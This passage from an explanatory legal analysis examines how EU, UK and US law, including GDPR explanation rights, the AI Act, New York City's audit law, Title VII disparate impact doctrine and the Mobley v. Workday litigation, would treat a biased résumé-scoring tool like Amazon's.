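In *SCHUFA*, the Court worried that people could be left without an explanation because two companies were involved. The bank had made the decision but could not explain the score. The credit agency could, but it said it had made no decision. Amazon built its own tool, so this problem would not have arisen there, but it could arise when an employer buys scores from a supplier.

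### What an explanation has to contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the credit agency gave her a score that suggested very good credit and told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight.

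The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would suffice, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must still explain its system, even if it is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed her result.

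For a résumé tool, such an answer might be that an applicant would have earned four stars instead of three without the word "women's". That would give a claimant most of what she needs to argue direct discrimination. However, if the model has 50,000 terms, the employer can choose from many true answers. It could tell her that another programming language would have earned her half a star, which is concise and intelligible but doesn't help her claim. The duty to describe the principles "actually applied" may rule out such a selective answer, but she would have trouble knowing that it was selective.

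Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The UK's 1998 Act protected companies much more, exempting trade secrets from the duty to explain the logic of an automated decision. Amazon could therefore probably have refused an explanation in 2015 even if its ratings had counted as decisions.

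The right can also be slow to enforce. An Austrian court gave a final ruling in CK's favour in October 2019, and she was still trying to enforce it when the EU court ruled on the case in February 2025. A rejected applicant usually has only months to start a discrimination claim.

### Why one file is not enough

Kelly-Lyth points out that data protection rights are highly individual and don't supply the comparative information that a discrimination claim needs. A woman can use them to learn her own score but not whether women scored lower than men.

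An expert in CK's case proposed that, besides the formula and CK's own values, the credit agency should list the scores it had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers. CK could then check that the explanation was accurate. A similar list from an employer, with each applicant's sex, would show whether women did worse than men. But the EU court gave CK no automatic right to other people's data. A company that objects to disclosing such data, or trade secrets, must show them to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

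Applicants could instead pool their own files. Suppose that women's scores are half a standard deviation below men's on average, as in the earlier example of the shortlists, and a trade union collects ratings from equal numbers of women and men. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms, it would need:

n ≈ 2 × 7.84 / 0.5² ≈ 63 people of each sex

That is feasible for a large employer. Detecting a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation would require about 1,570 people of each sex, which is not feasible. The same model would also need to have scored all of them for similar jobs. Volunteers may be unrepresentative, because a woman who thinks an employer rejected her unfairly has more reason to send in her rating than one who got the job. Kelly-Lyth adds that lawsuits based on mass requests for data face practical barriers.

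### The UK's looser rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened it. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Recruitment Rewired* (2026), the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed employers to make solely automated decisions since 5 February 2026, subject to safeguards and a right to challenge the result. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* notes that this does not cover special categories of data, such as ethnic origin. Applicants can still request their own data, though the Act confirms that the employer need only make a reasonable and proportionate search. New EU rulings no longer bind UK courts, so an applicant in Edinburgh can cite *SCHUFA* and CK's case only as persuasive authority.

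A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026 by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without all the required safeguards. Kingsley Napley reports that many of these employers believed a person was involved in the decision when that person had no real influence on the outcome. Employers often gave candidates only general information about their tools or referred them to a supplier's privacy policy, and many had not fully assessed whether the outcomes were biased.

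The ICO's evidence came from more than 30 employers that volunteered to talk to it. Employers with something to hide had less reason to volunteer, so practice among those that didn't may well be worse.

If these rules had applied in 2015, Amazon might have had to tell UK applicants about the tool, because a recruiter who never reads to the bottom of a list has little involvement in decisions about the applicants there. Applicants would have learned that software had scored them and that they could object, but not how the software treated women.

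### The EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system such as hiring software must examine the training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. The provider must also document how the system works and design it to log events automatically. The employer must keep those logs for at least six months.

Kelly-Lyth criticised the original proposal because it required plenty of documentation about high-risk systems but gave job applicants no access to it. Applicants still can't demand the documentation under the final Act, but an employer must tell them if it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. If such a decision significantly affects an applicant in a way she considers harmful to her rights, she can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Both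 rights apply even if the decision is only partly automated.

Applicants cannot rely on these duties yet. Amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which widened the exemption for bias testing, postponed the high-risk duties for recruitment software to 2 December 2027.

Had the duty to notify applicants applied in 2015, it would have revealed the tool to everyone it scored in the EU, which no right of access could have done. The explanation would have covered the role of the rating, though perhaps not the penalty for the word "women's". Neither the notice nor the explanation would have included figures for women and men. The duty to examine the training data might have led Amazon's engineers to find the problem sooner, but they had found it by 2015.

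Amazon might have replied that the Act did not apply. The Act excludes testing and development before a system goes into service, and the company says its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. But the exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. If recruiters looked at the tool's ratings while searching for real hires, as Dastin's sources said, Amazon would have struggled to argue that the exclusion applied.

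### Equality bodies with powers to investigate

An equality body, such as the Dutch institute that considered Facebook's job advertisements, is a public institution that promotes equal treatment and helps victims of discrimination. Two EU directives of 2024 set minimum standards for these bodies. One, Directive (EU) 2024/1500, covers sex discrimination at work. Member states had until 19 June 2026 to put both into national law.

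An equality body that suspects discrimination must be able to open an inquiry, after a complaint or on its own initiative, unless national law gives that task to another authority. National law must also provide effective access to the information and documents needed to establish whether discrimination occurred. An investigator could therefore ask for every applicant's scores, which a single applicant lacks. The directives also require that equality bodies have a role in court proceedings, where they could use the findings.

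An equality body needs grounds for suspicion before it investigates, and one with a small staff will rarely look into software it has never heard of. In 2015 the UK's Equality and Human Rights Commission already had the power to investigate suspected discrimination and demand documents, but no one outside Amazon knew of anything to investigate. A tip from one of the people who later spoke to Dastin would have given the Commission grounds for suspicion.

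### Notices and audits in the United States

American claimants can obtain documents through court-ordered discovery once they have sued. Several states and New York City also require employers to disclose or keep information before anyone sues. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes the laws of Illinois, Connecticut and New York City. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, covers Colorado. California has separate civil rights and privacy regulations.

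| Place | Position in December 2026 | Main duties | Does it cover a tool that only advises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | In force since July 2023 | Yearly bias audit, published summary, notice to candidates | Only if its output outweighs every other criterion or overrules human judgment |
| California (civil rights rules) | In force since October 2025 | Keep data from automated systems for four years | Yes |
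| Illinois | In force since January 2026, but detailed rules on notice postponed | Notice that the employer uses AI | Probably |
| California (privacy rules) | Duties on automated decisions start in January 2027 | Notice, access to information about the decision, in some cases an opt-out | Not if a person genuinely reviews the output |
| Colorado | Starts in January 2027 unless a court delays it | Notice before use, explanation after a rejection, records for three years | Yes, if it affects the outcome |
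| Connecticut | Starts in October 2027 | Notice of the tool's name, its purpose and the data it uses | Yes, if it is a substantial factor |

The Illinois notice would have revealed that Amazon used AI, but nothing about the AI's effects. It is uncertain whether applicants would have received even that, because the duty is to notify employees, and the state postponed its rules on the details in June 2026. California's civil rights rules would have required Amazon to keep the scores, which would help someone who already knew enough to sue. However, those rules do not require employers to tell applicants about a tool. California's privacy rules would have required a notice only if recruiters had left the decision to the software.

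Colorado's law fits Amazon's tool better, because it specifically covers output that affects a decision by ranking people. It replaces a 2024 statute that would have required employers to manage the risk of discrimination and assess their systems' impact, and relies on notices instead. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, an employer must explain the decision and the technology's role in it. The applicant can ask for a human review, where commercially reasonable, by someone who has access to the principal factors behind the output. The employer doesn't have to disclose the model's weights or trade secrets. Under this law, a woman whom Amazon rejected in Colorado would have learned that the tool had ranked her, and the reviewer might have learned why. She could not have sued over a missing notice, because only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. xAI, an AI company, challenged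 the 2024 statute in court, and in May 2026 the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the case might delay the new law.

New York City's Local Law 144 is the only one of these laws that would have produced figures for women and men. An independent auditor must calculate each group's impact ratio, which is its success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests disparate impact. The city requires employers to publish the ratios but not to reach 0.8.

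For a tool that gives scores, as Amazon's did, the audit counts how many people in each group scored above the median. This can hide a larger disparity at the top of the list. Suppose a fifth of applicants are women and their scores average a quarter of a standard deviation below men's. About 42% of the women and 52% of the men would score above the median, a ratio of 0.81, which is just above the threshold. But if recruiters read only the top five names in every hundred, a woman's chance of being among them would be about 59% of a man's.

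Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect, and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The others may not have been breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software, and some may have used no such software or sent their notices by email.

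For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits because New York City keeps no central collection. By November 2024 they had found 116, published by employers, software suppliers and auditors. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, had audits they could find. Many audits lacked demographic data on some applicants or pooled results without explaining how. Missing data can change the result. If 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9, but if another 20 rejected applicants who didn't state their sex were all women, the true ratio is 0.75.

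Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called it ineffective. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible city agency found one problem in 32 companies' audits, where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to most of the recommended changes.

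Local Law 144 would probably not have exposed Amazon's tool, even if the law had existed in 2015 and the tool had scored people for jobs in New York. Amazon could have decided that its recruiters gave more weight to other factors, and nobody outside the company would have been able to challenge that.

### Encouraging employers to publish

The UK has no equivalent of New York's audits. *Challenging Biased Hiring Algorithms* (Kelly-Lyth, 2021) proposes a "transparent recruitment scheme", run jointly by the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. The scheme would give employers an incentive to publish the equality figures in their data protection impact assessments, the written risk assessments that the GDPR requires before certain kinds of processing. Applicants could then see, without requesting anything, how an employer's tool treated women.

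Employers with bad figures may not join. This matters less if most other employers do, because applicants and journalists may then become suspicious of those that stay out. But an employer might have an innocent reason not to publish, such as having too few applicants for the figures to mean much.

Publishing also exposes employers to legal risk. *Null Compliance* points out that in New York the theoretical maximum fine for ignoring the law is $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. The UK could ban the use of published figures against employers in court, but claimants would then be unable to use the evidence they need. Connecticut offers a more limited incentive, since its courts may consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when they decide a discrimination claim.

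The figures might also be poor. Kingsley Napley reports that some employers the ICO spoke to had not completed a full impact assessment, and that many of the assessments the ICO reviewed did not meet the legal requirements. Gerchick and colleagues warn of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors choose whichever data or model gives the best-looking result. A scheme would need to specify which figures employers must provide, ideally how many women and men each tool scored and recommended for each type of job.

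By 2023 Kelly-Lyth wanted the law to require publication. British employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish their gender pay gaps since 2017, which sets a precedent. A voluntary scheme would almost certainly not have revealed Amazon's tool, because by 2015 the company knew the tool did not treat women and men alike and had no reason to publicise this. A legal duty could have revealed it, but only if the duty covered experimental software as soon as recruiters began to look at the results.

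## How would the claim run in the United States?

An American claimant can obtain far more information through a lawsuit than any notice or audit law requires an employer to disclose. To survive an early challenge, her complaint must contain enough facts to make discrimination plausible. If it does, the case moves to discovery, in which both sides must hand over relevant documents and data, and she may eventually see the scores and even the model.

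She would sue under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers from discriminating because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. She can allege disparate treatment, which requires intent, or disparate impact, which doesn't. A court can order back pay or a change of practice in either kind of case, but it can award damages for distress or to punish the employer only if the discrimination was intentional. Federal law caps those damages at $300,000 per person, even against the largest employers.

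### Did knowing about the bias make it intentional?

An explicit rule about sex counts as intentional discrimination even if the employer has nothing against women. In *Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled against Los Angeles's water and power department, which made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. A model that took each applicant's sex as an input and lowered women's scores would probably be unlawful for the same reason. Without such a rule, a claimant alleging intentional discrimination has to show that somebody wanted women to do worse, and nobody has reported that anyone at Amazon wanted this.

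Amazon knew by 2015 that the tool did not treat women and men alike, but that knowledge alone would probably not make the discrimination intentional, even if recruiters went on consulting the tool. In *Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave military veterans priority for government jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, so legislators could hardly have overlooked the effect on women. The Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" such an effect, not merely "in spite of" it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts use the same idea under Title VII. Under that test, an employer that keeps a biased tool because replacing it would take a year has acted in spite of the bias.

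Knowledge can still be evidence of intent if the employer had no other good reason to carry on. If managers had two versions of a tool that found good engineers equally well, and chose the one that recommended fewer women, a jury might conclude that they preferred that result. What we know of Amazon's conduct suggests that it did not, since it edited the programs to make them neutral. A claimant's lawyer would want to know how long that took and whether recruiters saw the unedited rankings in the meantime, but nobody has reported either.

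A claimant has a better argument about the penalty for attending a women's college. In *Bostock* (2020), the Supreme Court held that an employer who dismisses a man for being attracted to men discriminates because of sex, even if it was thinking only about sexual orientation, since it would have kept a woman who was attracted to men. The claimant could make the same argument against an employer that knowingly let software mark her down for her college, because a man could not have had that college on his résumé. The argument fails for the period before anyone knew about the penalty but is at least plausible after that. Its weakness is that the employers in *Bostock* had decided to dismiss somebody, whereas this employer would only have failed to stop a program.

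In *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading American case on hiring software, the judge rejected the claims of intentional discrimination, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). A woman suing over a tool like Amazon's would most likely have to rely on disparate impact too.

### One practice or 50,000?

The Supreme Court created disparate impact law in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disadvantaged Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

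A disparate-impact case now has three steps, according to *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that is otherwise hostile to the doctrine. The claimant must first show that the employer uses "a particular employment practice" that causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If it succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that would do less harm.

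The word "particular" could be a problem for anyone challenging a model with 50,000 terms. In *Wards Cove* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that non-white workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held most of the others. The Supreme Court held that these figures were not enough and that the workers had to isolate the specific practice responsible for the disparity. Congress overturned other parts of the ruling in 1991 but kept this requirement, with an exception. If the claimant can show that the elements of a decision-making process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

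An employer could reply that a weighted list of words is easy to separate. The gap between men's and women's average scores is simply the sum, over all the terms, of:

weight × (share of men who use the term − share of women who use it)

In the example of the 1,000 résumés, the word "women's" had a weight of −0.77. 30% of women and no men used it, so it contributed 0.23 to the gap.

But a score hurts an applicant only if it puts her below a cut-off, and whether one word does that depends on the other words on her résumé. The weights may also depend on one another. If the engineers delete "women's" and retrain the model, other words that the same women use may take over part of the penalty. To make its argument, the employer would also have to produce the weights, which the claimant lacks.

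Congress's official memorandum on the 1991 Act illustrates the exception with *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, in which Alabama had set minimum heights and weights for prison guards. Because both requirements were meant to measure strength, a court could analyse them as one practice. By the same reasoning, 50,000 words used together to measure an applicant's suitability for a job should count as one practice.

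A claimant might sometimes prefer to challenge a single element of the selection process. *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned a written test for promotion that about 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed. The state then promoted a higher proportion of the Black candidates than of the white ones, but the Supreme Court held that this did not excuse the test. An employer therefore could not defend biased scores by favouring women at the interview stage. *Teal* less clearly covers the weight given to one word, because failing the test eliminated a candidate, whereas a word only raises or lowers a score.

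### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally see evidence of disparate impact if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's.

In the example of the 1,000 applicants, the model recommended 2% of the women and 5.75% of the men. The ratio of these rates is 0.35, far below the 0.8 threshold. With 50 recommendations in all, the model would have had to recommend nine women instead of four to reach the threshold.

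The rule does not account for chance. Suppose an employer picks five of 20 men and one of five women. The rates are 25% and 20%, so the ratio is exactly 0.8. If the employer had rejected that one woman, the ratio would be zero. Under the guidelines, a large gap may therefore not count if the numbers are small, and a smaller gap may count if it is statistically and practically significant.

Courts don't have to follow the four-fifths rule, and many rely more on significance tests. In *Hazelwood* (1977), the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make chance a doubtful explanation. The gap for the 1,000 applicants was 2.2 standard deviations, so a claimant with those numbers would easily show adverse impact under the four-fifths rule, but only narrowly under a significance test.

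If the tool penalised only the word "women's", a claimant could well fail to show a disparity under the four-fifths test. If 30% of women use the word, the penalty would have to cut their chances by more than two-thirds to bring women's selection rate below 80% of men's. If only 10% use it, rejecting all of them would still leave women's rate at about 90% of men's.

### Does matching past hiring make a model job-related?

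An employer that trained its model on past hiring decisions might show that the model predicts those decisions well. That probably does not make the model "job related", a term that Title VII does not define.

Under the Uniform Guidelines, one way for an employer to validate a selection procedure is to show criterion-related validity. This requires data showing that the procedure predicts, or is significantly correlated with, "important elements of work behavior". Being hired is not work behaviour, so even a model that reproduced the recruiters' choices perfectly would not meet this requirement.

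The closest Supreme Court precedent is *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975). A paper mill gave applicants general ability tests. To defend the tests, it hired a psychologist, who compared workers' scores with their supervisors' judgments of which worker in a pair was better. The Court rejected the study, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had meant by "better", and partly because the workers studied were mostly white and experienced, while many applicants were nonwhite and inexperienced. In machine learning terms, these are essentially the problems of a bad label and an unrepresentative test set.

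Legal scholars disagree about how much this part of the law will help claimants. Barocas and Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that the main question is whether the model predicts something relevant to the job. If it does, they expect the model to survive most legal challenges, because these models are designed to find such correlations. Title VII would then miss much of the discrimination that comes from flawed data, since a model trained on that data can be reasonably accurate and still reproduce its flaws.

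Kim, in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), objected that the employer's defence is almost automatic if it only requires showing that a model correlates with what it was built to predict. A model built by searching data for correlations will always meet that test, so the correlation proves very little. Kim would require employers to show that a model is statistically valid and free of problems such as biased or unrepresentative data. She cited the text of Title VII in support, which forbids employers to "classify" applicants in ways that deprive them of opportunities because of sex or another protected characteristic.

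Andrews and Bucher, in *Automating Discrimination*, looked at the problem from the point of view of women. They explain that hiring models look for traits shared by people who have succeeded "by some measure", such as a company's top managers. If those people are mostly men, the model will favour men's traits. In 2018, men held 81% of the technical jobs at Microsoft and 77% at Apple. Andrews and Bucher also complain that companies sell hiring tools without evidence that the tools identify qualified people. (Their account of Amazon is unreliable, as it has the tool rejecting applicants outright.)

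The dispute matters less for a model trained on hiring decisions than for one trained on managers' reviews. Even on Barocas and Selbst's view, the employer has to predict something relevant to the job, and recruiters' past choices are relevant only if the recruiters chose well. A court might accept managers' reviews as a label even if stereotypes had lowered women's ratings, but *Albemarle* gives a claimant a good reason to ask how the managers arrived at those ratings.

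A tool as close to random as Dastin's sources described would have trouble on either view.

### Finding an alternative

The last step is harder for an American claimant than for a European one. In the EU, the employer has to prove that its practice was necessary, but under Title VII the claimant has to show that a better practice existed and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

An EU court could treat Amazon's edited version of the algorithm as proof that the original penalties had been unnecessary. Under Title VII, however, Amazon could answer that it never refused to use a less discriminatory version, because it wrote one as soon as it found the problem. That would be a good answer if the edits worked, but not if the managers knew they hadn't.

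The claimant also has fewer alternatives to suggest. The 1991 Act forbids employers to use different cut-offs for women and men on employment-related tests, or to adjust the results by sex. If a résumé score counts as such a test, the employer could not set a lower cut-off for women, even if it knew the scores undervalued them. It would have to correct the model's training instead.

Some employers worry that even this is unlawful, because of *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better than the others. The Supreme Court held that this discriminated against the candidates who had done well, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence to think it would lose a disparate impact case. But those candidates had already studied for the exam and passed it, whereas an employer that retrains a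 model before scoring anyone takes nothing away from an identifiable person, a distinction Kim drew in another paper. It is therefore safest to look for bias before anyone applies.

### Suing without seeing the software

In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which supplies recruiting software to other companies. Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software and had not got any of them. Some rejections came within hours, which suggested that no person had read his application. BIN 1230 reports that his résumé listed Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. The plaintiffs argue that the name could have indicated his race, much as the name of a women's college could indicate an applicant's sex.

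As with the rejections of Mr Efobi, the British postman, the strength of this evidence depends on how likely Mobley was to get each job. The plaintiffs say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had that chance of success, independently of the others, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be about 1 in 2,700. If his chance was only 2% each time, perhaps because he aimed high or his résumé was weak, the probability would be about 13%.

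At this stage, though, he did not have to prove anything, because an American court assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they make the claim plausible. Judge Rita Lin dismissed an earlier version of the complaint. In July 2024 she let the disparate impact claims over race, age and disability proceed, according to *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (Law and the Workplace, 2025). Mr Efobi, by contrast, lost because a tribunal had to decide his case on the evidence he already had.

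Workday argued that it was not Mobley's employer. Lin accepted that it might be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed the job of rejecting or advancing applicants over to its software. She ruled that Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software was "participating in the decision-making process" and not just applying the employers' own criteria, and she quoted the ruling a year later in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Workday would not be liable as an agent if it had supplied only the equivalent of a spreadsheet that employers could sort as they liked.

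The order of 16 May 2025 let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must opt into. Workday objected that employers could switch its AI features off, that the effects might differ between employers, and that some applicants were unqualified. Lin replied that Mobley had identified a "unified policy", the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". Lin reasoned that whether this policy disadvantaged older people could be decided for the whole group together, even if some employers' results showed no disadvantage.

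Two parts of the order would help a woman challenging a tool like Amazon's. First, she would not need to show that the software rejected anyone by itself. Workday's tool labels applicants' skills a "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" match for the job, and Lin thought that passing on a "low" could amount to denying a recommendation. A two-star rating from Amazon's tool is much the same. Second, to seek a ban on the tool, she would not need to show that she would otherwise have got the job, because the injury is having to compete on unequal terms, though she might need to show more to win money. But this was a preliminary ruling based mainly on Mobley's allegations, and Lin left Workday free to challenge the group again after discovery.

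In March 2026, the court let the disparate impact claims proceed and allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite some of their disability and California claims, according to Mealey's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026). In June, Workday failed to get the California claims dismissed. The law firm Duane Morris reports that the judge removed a new claim about Asian American applicants and the allegation that Workday was liable for its own hiring, because the plaintiffs had raised them too late, not because they were wrong in law.

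In July, Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). Some appeal courts elsewhere have held that applicants can't. A woman suing under Title VII would not face this problem, because that statute explicitly mentions applicants.

### What discovery produced

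In her 2025 order, Lin had thought Workday could probably obtain the data it needed to notify people, because its contracts normally stopped it from looking at applicants' personal information but made an exception for court orders. She also suggested working out ages from graduation years. In a sex discrimination case, an expert could similarly infer applicants' sex from their first names, though this would misclassify some of them.

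A year later, a different judge, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, took a narrower view of what Workday had to hand over. Maatman, Brown and Underwood summarise her order of 29 May 2026 in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The plaintiffs wanted data on everyone who had applied to Workday's customers. Beeler refused, because a party has to produce only what it controls, and the exception for court orders did not give Workday a right to demand its customers' data. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate.

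Beeler also refused to order Workday to produce the data from its own bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the data. The plaintiffs pointed out that Workday had mentioned the tests in a fact sheet about its AI, but Beeler held that this did not waive the privilege.

The plaintiffs did get the workforce reports that Workday files with the government. Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers, so the reports might show whether it knew of possible disparities. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), the court added that even imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value".

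The ruling on bias tests is worrying because it lets a company advertise that it tests for bias while keeping the results secret. However, employers would have less reason to test if they had to give every bad result to the other side's lawyers. The privilege also protects only what lawyers prepare to give advice, not the underlying facts. An employer that has applicants' résumés and scores would normally still have to produce them, and the claimant's expert could then run a new test.

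Amazon would have been in a weaker position than Workday. It built the tool for its own hiring and held the résumés, so it could not have told a claimant to get the data from someone else. Its engineers seem to have found the bias in the ordinary course of their work, and a court would probably not treat what they wrote about it as legal advice.

If Workday is right, discovery has not yet given Mobley a strong statistical case. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to approve nationwide class actions. These would cover everyone in the defined groups, which now include women, unless they opted out. Workday opposed this in November and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments that the plaintiffs' expert had no data on applicants' ages and would not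 give an opinion on causation, and that there is no evidence Workday's AI scored most of the group.

Workday also points out that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most applications end in rejection or silence whatever software the employer uses, so the outcomes would look alike even if the features halved older people's chances. The useful comparison is between success rates by age with and without the features, but the plaintiffs have struggled to get that data. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

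### The federal government changes sides

Early in Mobley's case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, supported him in court and cited its own guidance on disparate impact and AI. It later deleted the guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws.

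The EEOC has since stopped investigating complaints on that basis. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, objected that employers were increasingly using AI tools, which can have "inherent biases". The change matters because the EEOC can subpoena an employer's records before anyone sues. An investigator could have asked Workday's customers for the data that Mobley's lawyers are still trying to obtain.

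On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel gave the EEOC the opinion that describes the three steps. The Office concluded that the Uniform Guidelines were unconstitutional. It reasoned that nearly every hiring method produces some disparity, so employers who fear lawsuits over disparities will start making decisions by race, and that the Constitution forbids the government to push them into doing so. It cited *Ricci* as an example and proposed that courts use disparate impact only to detect practices likely to conceal intentional discrimination.

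It would make each of the three steps harder for claimants. To show that a practice caused the disparity, they would have to rule out external factors and the employer's other practices. They would also have to include specific facts about causation in their first complaint. A complaint like Mobley's, based largely on a long run of rejections, might not get past that stage.

Employers would only have to show that a practice was "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The Office would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related. It also objects to how detailed the Uniform Guidelines are, since they list 34 essential items for documenting a study of criterion-related validity.

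The claimant's alternative would have to work just as well and cost no more, and she would lose if that were "reasonably debatable". This would be a serious obstacle for anyone challenging a model trained on biased decisions, because a fairer model looks less accurate when measured against those decisions.

Even so, Amazon's tool might fail the lighter test. The Office accepts that an employer can be liable for arbitrary practices with "no plausible job-relatedness", and it is hard to see why an employer would mark down an applicant for being captain of a women's chess club. An employer would answer that the practice was scoring résumés, which is obviously related to hiring. The result would then depend on whether the court considered the tool in general or the patterns it had learned, and on whether the claimant could show what those patterns were.

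The opinion has some weak points as a reading of Title VII. In *Griggs* the Supreme Court ruled against an employer despite a finding that it had not meant to discriminate, which is hard to reconcile with a search for hidden intent, although the Office suggests that the finding was questionable. Congress also wrote "business necessity" into the statute, and most people would not call something a necessity because it is "convenient". For the standard that alternatives must meet, the Office cites *Wards Cove*, but the 1991 Act requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision. The Office can reply that *Wards Cove* quoted a 1988 case, though only four justices had joined that part of the earlier opinion.

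The constitutional argument is also stronger for race than for sex, because courts apply their strictest test to government action based on race and a somewhat less strict one to action based on sex. The Office did not address age discrimination, because the Constitution gives age less protection, so its opinion does not cover Mobley's age claim. A woman's claim falls between race and age claims. The Office treats sex much like race, but nearly all of its reasoning concerns race.

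On 21 July 2026, the EEOC also voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which companies with at least 100 employees count their workers by race and sex. Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that the EEOC has required them since 1966. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate to diversify their workforces. Critics said the EEOC would lose an important way to find patterns of discrimination. The reports cover employees, not applicants, so they could not have shown how a résumé tool treated women. But they are among the few documents that Mobley's lawyers won in discovery, and a company that no longer has to compile them may have nothing similar to hand over.

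The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. By October 2026 it had sent its proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and there seems to have been no news of a final decision since. The federal government's personnel agency, OPM, has already removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules.

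### What private claimants and states can still do

None of this has changed Title VII. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion does not have the force of law, though the firm expects employers to use the opinion's arguments in court. A woman must still file a complaint with the EEOC before she sues, but she doesn't need the agency's support. She can ask it for a notice that lets her go to court, where the same three steps still apply.

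She would have to pay for more of the work herself. A statistician who can analyse hundreds of thousands of applications is expensive, and without the EEOC, lawyers will probably take such cases only when they can represent a large group. A woman rejected by a small employer, or by one of 500 models if it scored few people, might not find a lawyer.

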